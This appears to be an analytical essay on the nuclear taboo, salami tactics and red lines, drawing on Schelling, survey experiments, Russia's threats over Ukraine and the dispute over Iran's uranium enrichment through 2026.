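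These wars differ in how close anyone came to using the weapons. Early in 1968 American commanders made plans to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case the besieged base at Khe Sanh was about to fall, and Johnson stopped them when he found out. Schelling said that using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan "wouldn't even have been thought of" by the Soviet leadership. He inferred this from the lack of any public discussion, which is weak evidence because the Soviet government was so secretive.

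### Why leaders have held back

Schelling explains the non-use of nuclear weapons as a convention. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks convention is only part of the explanation. In a 1999 paper, summarised in CISAC's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, she described a "nuclear taboo" that went beyond personal moral qualms and had important effects on what states did. In her account, leaders came to believe that using the weapons was wrong and that civilised states do not do it.

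T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers the word "tradition" to the stronger "taboo". He emphasises that a state that used the weapons would damage its reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Sceptics say that fear of retaliation, or a lack of suitable targets, is enough to explain why states have not used them.

| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | What it predicts |
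| --- | --- | --- |
| Convention | Use would destroy a limit that both sides rely on | Restraint covers even tiny weapons, and one use might end it |
| Taboo | Use would be wrong | Leaders refuse even if use would work and nobody could retaliate |
| Reputation | Other states would condemn the user or copy it | Leaders weigh this cost and may pay it when the stakes are very high |
| Deterrence | The enemy or its ally would strike back | Restraint protects only states that can retaliate or have a nuclear protector |
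| Little military use | Other weapons do the job as well | Restraint ends when a suitable target appears |

Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other. It is a weaker explanation when the enemy had none, and Schelling noted that this was true of every case he discussed in detail. Deterrence can still partly explain American restraint in Korea and Vietnam, because North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful backers. It is harder to apply to the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the guerrillas' foreign backers were very unlikely to start a nuclear war on their behalf.

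The argument that nuclear weapons have gone unused because they have limited military use is stronger than Schelling allowed. In 1966 a group of American scientists studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would achieve little against troops dispersed in forests, while American bases would be excellent targets if the enemy got some of its own. Before the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell ordered a similar study and learned that destroying a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons.

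Even this evidence is hard to interpret. Some of the scientists later said they had started the study out of moral alarm but kept to military arguments because they expected officers to listen to those. A taboo can therefore influence people even when the record shows them all talking about targets.

Restraint in the 1950s looks more like a convention or a concern for reputation than a taboo in Tannenwald's sense. Dulles felt constrained by other people's beliefs about nuclear weapons, which he did not share. Tannenwald answers that the taboo developed gradually and that later leaders came to believe in it. Johnson's speech and the reaction to the neutron bomb are reasonable evidence for that. Fear, a lack of good targets and allied opinion probably produced the early restraint, and the long record of non-use then became a reason to continue it. Schelling's theory applies to the later stage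 and explains why the line settled at "none" once states were already holding back.

### What survey experiments show

If a moral taboo were widespread, ordinary people should reject nuclear weapons even when they work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) with a representative sample of about 750 Americans. Participants read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers kept the nuclear strike's chance of success at 90 per cent and varied the conventional strike's chance.

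| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Participants who preferred the nuclear strike |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | About 19% |
| 70% | About 39% |
| 45% | About 51% |

The researchers concluded that the public's aversion was weak and looked little like a taboo. Their results fit Schelling's theory better. About four in five people chose conventional weapons when nuclear weapons would work equally well, so they did see a difference in kind between the two. Most of those who opposed nuclear use said they feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is the reason Schelling's theory would suggest.

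Sagan and Valentino posed a harsher choice in a 2015 survey of about 780 Americans, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American ship and a ground invasion had stalled. The president could keep advancing on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by destroying the city of Mashhad. When a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred it to the ground war. When it would kill two million, 48 per cent still did. In both versions, about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. About 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing raid that killed 100,000 to the ground war, so making the attack nuclear reduced support by roughly eleven percentage points.

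Some later studies qualify these findings. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional version and found that a strong majority thought it wrong to target civilians, especially when the survey raised questions of law and ethics. *Still Taboo?* (2021), by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, found that support for a nuclear strike fell when people read vivid descriptions of its effects. But *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reported similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found many people in each country willing to back a nuclear strike that offered a military advantage.

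These experiments are weak evidence of what a president would do. Participants have no responsibility for the result and only a few minutes to think. The scenarios also give odds and casualty figures that no adviser could honestly promise, and mostly leave out what the enemy, its allies and other nuclear states would do next. Those consequences are the main reason for restraint in Schelling's account, so experiments that omit them test his theory only loosely.

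Officials behaved more cautiously when they had to play out a crisis move by move. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Schelling described games from the early 1960s in which American officials and officers, sometimes with NATO colleagues, acted out confrontations with the Soviet Union. He had expected to bring the players to the brink of nuclear war easily, but even when the organisers fed the teams false information to provoke them, it rarely worked. Reid Pauly found the same reluctance in the records of such games (*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, 2018). These were also only games, and the players were a particular group of cautious people. Taken with the surveys, they suggest that restraint has depended more on leaders and their advisers than on public opposition to using nuclear weapons.

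### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* lists later signals, including threats to resume nuclear testing and the transfer of short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus.

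The most dangerous period was probably the autumn of 2022, when Russia's army was retreating. On 21 September, Putin promised to use all available means to protect Russian territory and ended, "This is not a bluff" (quoted in the blog post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*). Russia then announced that it had annexed the Ukrainian regions it partly held. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that most of Russia's threats during the war were frightening allusions or gestures. It makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for a possible nuclear detonation to stop Ukraine's advance.

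Russia's published doctrine allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only when the existence of the state was in jeopardy. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, interprets the annexations as an attempt to make the loss of occupied land count as a threat to the state's existence. Few governments accepted this, since Russia could end any danger to itself by withdrawing. In November 2024 Russia loosened the wording to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Whether a threat is critical is a matter of degree, and the wording leaves that judgement to Russia.

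Foreign governments responded with a much simpler rule. China, India and Germany spoke out against any nuclear use, and in November 2022 the G20 summit in Bali declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Nobody seems to have proposed that a small enough explosion would be acceptable. This fits Schelling's theory well, though deterrence also mattered, since American officials had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences.

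Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons have proved "essentially unusable" and ineffective as a means of coercion. That goes further than the evidence. He acknowledges that nobody knows for certain whether Russia was considering using them in 2022. Russia's threats may also have partly worked. Umland and Budjeryn complain in the Polish version of their essay, in Nowa Europa Wschodnia, that Western fear of escalation has limited military aid to Ukraine. Zhou (2026) has stronger evidence for the claim in *Russia’s grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons* that the world's largest arsenal has not helped Russia on the battlefield.

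Other experts are more pessimistic. Hoekema (2026), in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal", and MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* says the taboo is "fast diminishing" because world leaders make explicit threats. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* takes the opposite view.

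Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of erosion. Threats are a poor measure, because they frighten people only while the weapons are seen as exceptional. Dulles's programme was nearly the reverse of Putin's, because he wanted nuclear weapons to seem ordinary so that the United States could use them. Frequent threats could still weaken the limit on nuclear use if governments came to expect that somebody would eventually carry one out, since Schelling argues that the limit consists of expectations.

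The agreements around the tradition have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and the two governments are not negotiating another. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, proposes that the nuclear states begin by reissuing their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition. The statements would not be binding, but they would give each government some evidence of what the others still expect.

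## Salami tactics: gaining ground by steps too small to answer

Russia's threats over Ukraine openly challenged the limit on nuclear use. A government can also get past a limit through salami tactics, which are repeated small gains, each too minor to provoke the response that the total would.

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) traces the name to the late 1940s and to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that an intruder can begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and go on by degrees, so that no single step quite justifies carrying out a threat. He joked that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his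 feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

Each slice is a fait accompli, a change made without the other side's consent, which leaves it to accept the change or make the effort to reverse it. A fait accompli can also be a single act. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) explains the term with an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The third option is the fait accompli. If the robber came back every week to grab one banknote, he would be using salami tactics.

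A slippery slope differs from salami tactics because nobody has to plan it. People allow one exception, find the next one harder to refuse, and may end up somewhere none of them wanted to go. An open violation takes the whole gain in one step. In March 1935 Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the Treaty of Versailles allowed it 100,000 men, so other governments could see what they were choosing to tolerate.

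### When a rival lets a step pass

In Maass's model, one state decides whether to make a change at its rival's expense. If it does, the rival either accepts the change or retaliates, which can mean sanctions as well as war.

Suppose the step costs the rival *i* at once, and the rival expects to lose a further *x* to later steps if it does nothing. Retaliation costs *r* and has a probability *v* of reversing the step and preventing the later losses. A rival that accepts loses *i* + *x*. A rival that retaliates pays *r* for certain and still loses *i* + *x* if retaliation fails, so its expected loss is *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*). It does better to accept when

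*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

The rival accepts a step when it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save. A state that expects its rival to accept should take the step whenever its present and future gains outweigh what it loses by taking it.

Maass draws five conditions from this. The rival is more likely to accept the step if retaliation would demand a lot of it, if retaliation would probably fail to reverse the step, and if it has little fear of what comes next. The state is more likely to try if the step demands little of it and if it expects further gains. A state can influence the rival's fear by talking more easily than it can the other conditions, so a state that takes such a step tends to call it lawful, blame local people or disobedient officers, and insist that it wants nothing more.

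His older case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison's agents encouraged local revolts, which gave the United States a pretext to annex the district around Baton Rouge in 1810. It took the area around Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining Spanish forts, and the government said he had exceeded his orders. Spain was already losing the rest of its American empire and could not sustain a war, so it ceded Florida in 1819.

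His other case, Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, shows that a state may act even when it expects punishment. Russia's leaders probably foresaw sanctions when they annexed Crimea in 2014, but they valued the territory highly and thought nobody could reverse the annexation.

Maass chose both cases because they fit the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the model more than they test it. The model also describes a single step and represents the rest of the series with *x*, so it doesn't show how the losses build up or when it becomes too late to respond.

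### An illustration with twenty steps

In an invented example, an aggressor plans twenty steps, each of which takes 1 unit of value from the defender. A response uses up 10 units of the defender's value. It always undoes the latest step and ends the series, but the defender can't recover what it lost earlier.

A defender who judges each step separately accepts a loss of 1 because responding would mean a loss of 10. After twenty steps, the defender has lost 20, although responding to the first step would have limited the total loss to 10.

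| When the defender responds | Already lost | Cost of responding | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At step 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| At step 6 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| At step 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| At step 11 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At the eleventh step, the defender loses exactly as much by responding as it saves, and after that it loses more than it saves. A defender who needs eleven steps to recognise the pattern has therefore recognised it too late to gain by responding.

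The choice therefore depends on what the defender believes at the start. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to the aggressor wanting all twenty steps, and otherwise expects the aggressor to stop after one. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 1 + 19*q*, which exceeds 10 once *q* is above 9/19, or about 47 per cent. An aggressor who can keep *q* at 40 per cent can take the first step unopposed. In this simple version, a second step would reveal that the aggressor wants all twenty, so a real aggressor needs a new reason each time to persuade the defender that this step is the last.

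Doubt about whether a response will work matters just as much. If a response succeeds only half the time, even a defender who is certain that all twenty steps are coming gains nothing, on average, by responding to the first.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that earlier losses are permanent. If a response could recover everything, the defender could wait until the eleventh step and then give up 10 to get back 11. So an aggressor has good reason to make each slice irreversible before taking the next.

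So far we have assumed that the defender sees every step clearly. Suppose instead that the limit is 100 units and the defender's estimates scatter around the true figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. To avoid false accusations, the defender objects only when its estimate is above 106. If the other side is exactly at the limit, the defender will wrongly object about 2 per cent of the time. But if the other side is at 103, the defender will object only about 16 per cent of the time, and even at 106 it will miss half the breaches. Repeating the measurement helps if the errors are independent, but not if every estimate is off in the same direction.

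The game changes if nobody can breach the limit by a small amount. Suppose the smallest possible breach means a loss of 12 for the defender, and reversing it means a loss of 10. The defender will reverse it even if it is sure that no other breach will follow, and an aggressor who understands this has no reason to begin. Categorical lines may resist salami tactics for this reason, but only if the defender would lose more from the smallest breach than from responding. If the only available response were a war in which the defender would lose 1,000, it would not respond to a loss of 12 either.

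### Weak points in red lines

A red line is a limit announced with a threat to respond if it is crossed. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats an international crisis as a contest between a challenger who wants to take something and a defender who draws red lines to prevent it. He argues that challengers look for four weaknesses:

- The line is arbitrary, so that a point just past it looks much like a point just before it.
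- The line is imprecise, and the two sides can dispute where it runs.
- The defender can't verify whether the challenger has crossed it.
- The line is incomplete and leaves a way round.

Salami tactics mainly exploit arbitrary lines. The other weaknesses can allow a large gain in one move.

Both sides used such tactics in the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's two case studies. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The United States and Britain flew supplies in, which left Soviet commanders to decide whether to shoot down unarmed transport planes. Altman found that governments in such crises try to take as much as they can without overtly firing on the other side, and that they don't necessarily win by convincing the enemy that they are readier to fight.

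He also collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized a piece of another's territory by fait accompli. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted grey areas, either ambiguous stretches of border or islands awkwardly placed between two countries. By his 2018 count, states seized islands 36 times, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war.

The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret alone because grey areas are also where states already have rival claims, so some of the land grabs might have happened even with clearer borders. Altman has found only a few long series of slices in these records, including Germany's gains in the 1930s, the Indian–Chinese border around 1959 to 1962, and the Spratly Islands over several decades. Most land grabs are one-off seizures. A weapons programme seems better suited to salami tactics, because a factory can add a little to the stock every day.

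### Where to draw a line against a bomb

A government that wants to stop another from getting nuclear weapons can draw its red line at any of several points, some involving enrichment and others involving reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Red line | In its favour | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear test | Conspicuous, and monitoring stations detect all but very small explosions | A state can build bombs without testing them |
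| No finished weapon | Names the thing people fear | Outsiders can't see it, and a state can keep the parts separate |
| No work on weapon design | Would stop a programme early | The work is small, easy to hide and hard to tell from other research |
| No uranium above a set grade or amount | Inspectors can measure it | One more kilogram makes little difference |
| No enrichment or reprocessing plant | A state either has a plant or doesn't | Small enrichment plants are easy to hide, and states claim a right to build them |

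Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East left room for dispute about what counted as a weapon. In November 1968 American officials asked its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant, and he suggested that a device Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count. South Africa later built six bombs without a full test. A line drawn at work on weapons is even harder to apply, because scholars with decades of hindsight still disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued a bomb or only explored the idea.

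A ban on reprocessing plants has sometimes worked. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing, and both did, but both depended on the United States for protection. Such a ban has to cover enrichment plants as well, or a state could still make bomb material by enriching uranium.

The clearest lines are therefore at the two ends of the path. But a state usually already has a bomb by the time it conducts a test, and a ban on plants requires it to give up what it may regard as its legal right. In between, while the material accumulates, a defender has little except numerical limits with which to draw a line.

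### Two red lines for Iran

Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says its programme is peaceful. In 2006 it enriched uranium with a single chain of 164 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the two types of uranium. The UN Security Council demanded that it suspend all enrichment. Iran refused, accepted sanctions, and by late 2013 had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The clear categorical line of "no enrichment" failed almost immediately because Iran had never agreed to it and nobody used enough force to impose it.

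By 2012 Iran's nuclear programme was already running, and the argument was about where to stop it. President Obama said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that it must not get the capability to build one. In September 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, describes the line as a stage of enrichment that Iran could not pass, with an implied threat of military action. In practice, the line meant enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one bomb after further enrichment, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms in gas form.

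Hymans and Gratias trace the dispute to different assumptions about testing. Netanyahu's position makes sense if having enough highly enriched uranium is practically the same as having a bomb, since a state could build a usable weapon without testing it. Obama's makes sense if Iran would want to test a weapon before relying on an arsenal, because the test would warn other states. Hymans and Gratias think it very unlikely that Iran would choose an arsenal of untested bombs, so they prefer Obama's line.

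But his line also had a gap. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2012 that American officials had singled out enrichment above 90 per cent as the decisive sign, which could suggest that they would tolerate work on warhead design or a refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Verification is a bigger difficulty. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that after producing the uranium Iran would need another year or two to make a bomb that a missile could carry. Inspectors don't track that work, so it would be much harder to detect and stop. If Iran moved the uranium to a secret site, a government that had waited for the weapon before acting might no longer have a target to strike.

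Netanyahu's line was an arbitrary number, but it seems to have held for a while, which counts against the view that such numbers invite small steps. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh 2012) cited an estimate that Iran might be only two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and noted that Iran "has proceeded carefully". Over the following year Iran kept its stock of 20 per cent gas below the danger level, partly by converting some of it into solid oxide for reactor fuel. It had 196 kilograms of the gas in November 2013, when an interim agreement stopped production. The published number and the threat behind it probably helped. However, the line did not cover centrifuges, and Iran added thousands of them in the same period, so it could have crossed the line faster if it had decided to.

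### The 2015 deal and the steps past it

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as gas. Both caps were to last fifteen years. Other caps covered the number and type of centrifuges.

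The negotiators chose the limits as a package, so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, this breakout time had been two or three months. The one-year goal was a reason for the whole set of limits, but it gave no special reason why a stock of 301 kilograms should be intolerable.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would abandon its commitments in stages, sixty days apart, unless the remaining parties gave it economic relief.

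| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 2019 | Passes the cap on its stock | 300 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriches to about 4.5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Expands work on advanced centrifuges | Small numbers, for research |
| November 2019 | Enriches at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there |
| January 2020 | Renounces the cap on working centrifuges | 5,060 |
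| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| February 2021 | Ends the extra inspections | Wider access for inspectors |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| November 2022 | Enriches to 60 per cent at Fordow too | No enrichment there |
| June 2025 | Has about 440 kg of 60 per cent uranium | None above 3.67 per cent |

The first two steps were tiny. Uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent is still ordinary reactor fuel, and no government would go to war over it. The steps to 20 and 60 per cent were much larger, because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes early. By the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s measure, the June 2025 stock, if enriched further, would have been enough for about ten bombs.

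According to Brewer and Nephew in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, the Trump administration tried to set a red line in 2019 by declaring any reduction in Iran's one-year breakout time unacceptable. But breakout time is calculated from other figures, and Iran could shorten it by a day or a week. By December 2021, Brewer and Miller put it at probably a month, and the United States had not attacked.

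The United States also had few ways left to respond short of force, because it had restored nearly all its sanctions before Iran's first step. The European governments started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited until September 2025 to bring back UN sanctions. Saab (2021), in *Washington must lay down its red lines to Iran*, complained that the Biden administration had not said what it would do if Iran stopped just short of a weapon.

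Some responses were covert. In November 2020 assassins used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, and in April 2021 an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute both attacks to Israel. Iran's parliament passed the law requiring 20 per cent enrichment within days of the killing, and the government announced 60 per cent enrichment two days after the explosion. These were Iran's two biggest steps, and neither looks like an attempt to avoid attention.

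### Slices or bargaining chips

Many analysts did not see Iran's early steps as progress toward a bomb. In 2019, critics of the breakout line writing for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy called the steps "primarily about political signaling rather than building a weapon". They pointed out that Iran had not threatened to reduce inspectors' access and inspectors would notice a rush to build a bomb within days. They were more worried about a secret plant.

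The order of events supports them. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, as Defense Priorities (2021), a think tank that favours military restraint, points out. Iran's government then announced its steps in advance and offered to undo them in return for sanctions relief. Under Maass's model, one would instead expect a state using salami tactics to play down its next step and make the last one permanent. Iran also had a legal argument, because the deal said that Iran would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

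The argument is weaker from February 2021, when Iran did cut inspectors' access. By then some of Iran's gains were also permanent. Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, as it had in 2015, but its engineers would still know how to run advanced centrifuges. In *A Nuclear Iran Is Not Inevitable*, Brewer argued that this knowledge "cannot be easily wiped away" and that a return to the deal was therefore worth less to the United States.

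A step can also serve both purposes. It works as a bargaining chip only if it brings Iran closer to a bomb, and Iran keeps that progress even if it fails to win the concessions it wants. The losses the defender expects from later steps, *x*, depend on Iran's purpose, because concessions would stop a state that is bargaining but not one that wants the bomb. American officials could not be sure which purpose Iran had, and its leaders may not have decided. In July 2024 American intelligence reported that Iran had taken steps that put it in a better position to build a nuclear device, "if it chooses to do so". *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) quoted this in support of declaring and enforcing a red line.

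Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, had already criticised this focus on a line, arguing that governments prefer tangible indicators and pay too little attention to the other side's goals. This is a fair criticism of diplomacy, but a government that tries to judge Iran's goals instead has much less to measure.

### Zero enrichment and the strikes

When talks resumed in April 2025, the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran could enrich to 3.67 per cent. He reversed himself the next day. In May he said that the United States could not allow even 1 per cent of an enrichment capability, which returned the demand to the categorical line of 2006.

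A ban on uranium enrichment is a clearer line than a 3.67 percent limit, because any working centrifuge is a breach and there is no small excess to argue about. But Iran had spent two decades and a great deal of money on enrichment, claimed a right to it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and refused to stop.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The attacks therefore enforced something close to Netanyahu's line, which he had set at the capability to build one, though by then Iran was far past the level marked on his drawing.

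Maass's inequality plausibly explains the timing. Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium was growing quickly, which raised the losses Israel expected from waiting. Attacking had also become less dangerous, because in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. This explanation comes after the event, and the same model could easily have been used to explain another year of restraint.

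The bombing did not restore the old limits. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but not the one at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the IAEA inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American officials believe more than 900 pounds (over 400 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium lie under the rubble. In July 2026 they insisted there would be no deal unless Iran handed it over (i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026)). Iran's security chief has said the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

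Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to settle the nuclear dispute. They missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Iran had pledged not to build a weapon, which is Obama's line, but Liebergen (2026) reported in *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, during the talks, that it still refused to give up enrichment.

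Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Without inspectors there, the agency can't tell whether Iran is keeping to a limit of 3.67 per cent, 60 per cent or zero.

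## Bright lines: the argument and its premises

Zero enrichment was the clearest limit anyone proposed for Iran, and Iran never accepted it. A line clearly needs more than a category to hold. Schelling made his case for categorical lines in pieces, over two books, and never set it out formally. It comes to roughly four premises:

1. The smallest possible breach is large, so nobody can cross the line by an amount too small to answer.
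2. Few rival lines lie nearby, so a state that wants more room can't propose a line slightly further on.
3. Each side knows where the line is, and knows that the other knows.
4. A breach is plain to third parties, who can blame and punish the state responsible.

If all four premises are true, a categorical line should survive pressure better than a numerical threshold. The argument also assumes that a large breach is worth responding to.

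### How large the smallest breach is

The premise that any breach of a bright line must be large is false if "large" means physically large. A state could cross "no nuclear weapons" by just a little, even though the limit seems to rule that out, because yields form a continuum. "No enrichment" is a stronger counterexample, since a single spinning centrifuge would breach it while producing almost nothing.

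Schelling argued that a government's response to a breach depends heavily on what it will have "tacitly acquiesced in" if it does nothing. A government that ignores the first small nuclear shell has accepted nuclear weapons in that war, however little damage the shell did, whereas one that ignores the 101st gas shell under a limit of 100 a day has accepted only one more shell. He also thought that breaking one limit could weaken others. Some restraints that people took for granted in limited wars might turn out to be by-products of the nuclear limit and disappear with it.

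The premise holds in this form, but it is no longer about categories alone, because a small breach has large implications only if governments already treat the category as important. Schelling accepted this, and wrote that a limit's authority is "in the expectations themselves". A newly announced category doesn't have that authority yet. When Iran began enriching uranium, several other states without nuclear weapons, including Japan and Germany, were already doing so legally. Iran's plant therefore didn't break a general expectation that such states never enrich, and it caused alarm because it was Iran's.

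### Rival lines nearby

In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling imagined trying to find a limit on nuclear weapons other than zero: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Allowing even one exceptional target, such as a bridge over the Yalu River on the Korea-China border, would make it easier to find a second and then a third, each nearly as tempting as the last.

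One objection is that some numbers stand out too. Schelling himself gave the example of oil royalties in the Middle East, where several agreements quickly converged on an equal split a few years after the Second World War. He also allowed that a parallel of latitude could serve as a limit when nothing better was available, and thought the 38th parallel had been a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea. American officers had chosen that line from a map in August 1945. North Korea invaded across it in 1950, and United Nations forces crossed it in the other direction a few months later, but the armies ended the war close to it.

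Round numbers are a partial exception to the premise. Because they are scarce, a bargainer can defend 50 per cent more easily than 53. But a round number usually has other round numbers on both sides, while "none" has no comparable neighbour. A state that finds 100 missiles too few, for example, can propose 150 or 200, and either would be about as easy to remember.

More seriously, categories can have close neighbours too. Schelling observed that the United States had given the French in Indochina equipment but no troops, and that it could have added air support without seeming as involved as it would with ground forces. These differences in kind form a ladder, which the United States climbed in Vietnam over the following decade. It had fewer than a thousand military advisers there in 1960 and about 16,000 by the end of 1963. In March 1965 it began sustained bombing of the North and landed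 3,500 marines. By the end of that year it had about 184,000 troops there.

Schelling had written that nobody could establish a limited amount of ground participation, and the episode supports him on this point. Once the marines had landed, there was no obvious number at which to stop. But the earlier categories did not prevent escalation either, because they divided it into steps that a president could take one at a time. A categorical line is therefore much stronger at the end of a scale, between "none" and "some", than in the middle of a series of categories.

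### Whether both sides see the same line

Each government has to know where the line is and know that the other knows it too. If North thinks South is unaware of a limit, it may excuse a breach as a mistake, and South can then breach the limit on purpose and claim ignorance. A simple category helps here because it leaves little to explain. It also helps a government control its own forces, since an officer under fire can follow "no nuclear weapons" more reliably than a rule about permitted sizes and targets.

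Categories still need interpretation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard illustration in 1958: a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases. The disputes over India's "peaceful" explosion and Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons were of this kind.

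This limits the premise, because most acts fall in the core. However, between rivals, a small area of ambiguity can produce most of the disputes. Visitors to a park don't usually choose their vehicles to test the rule, but a state looking for an advantage will search for a doubtful case and build its programme around it.

Numerical limits have the opposite weakness. It takes no interpretation to see that 301 kilograms exceeds a limit of 300, but someone has to weigh the material, and both sides have to trust the measurement.

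### Whether outsiders can see a breach

The fourth premise is the weakest, because making a ban categorical does not make breaches visible. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Although the ban was categorical, other governments could not prove the breach for many years. The premise therefore fails as a general claim, but it holds for acts that are hard to hide, so third parties help uphold a line against using nuclear weapons but may not help uphold one against possessing them.

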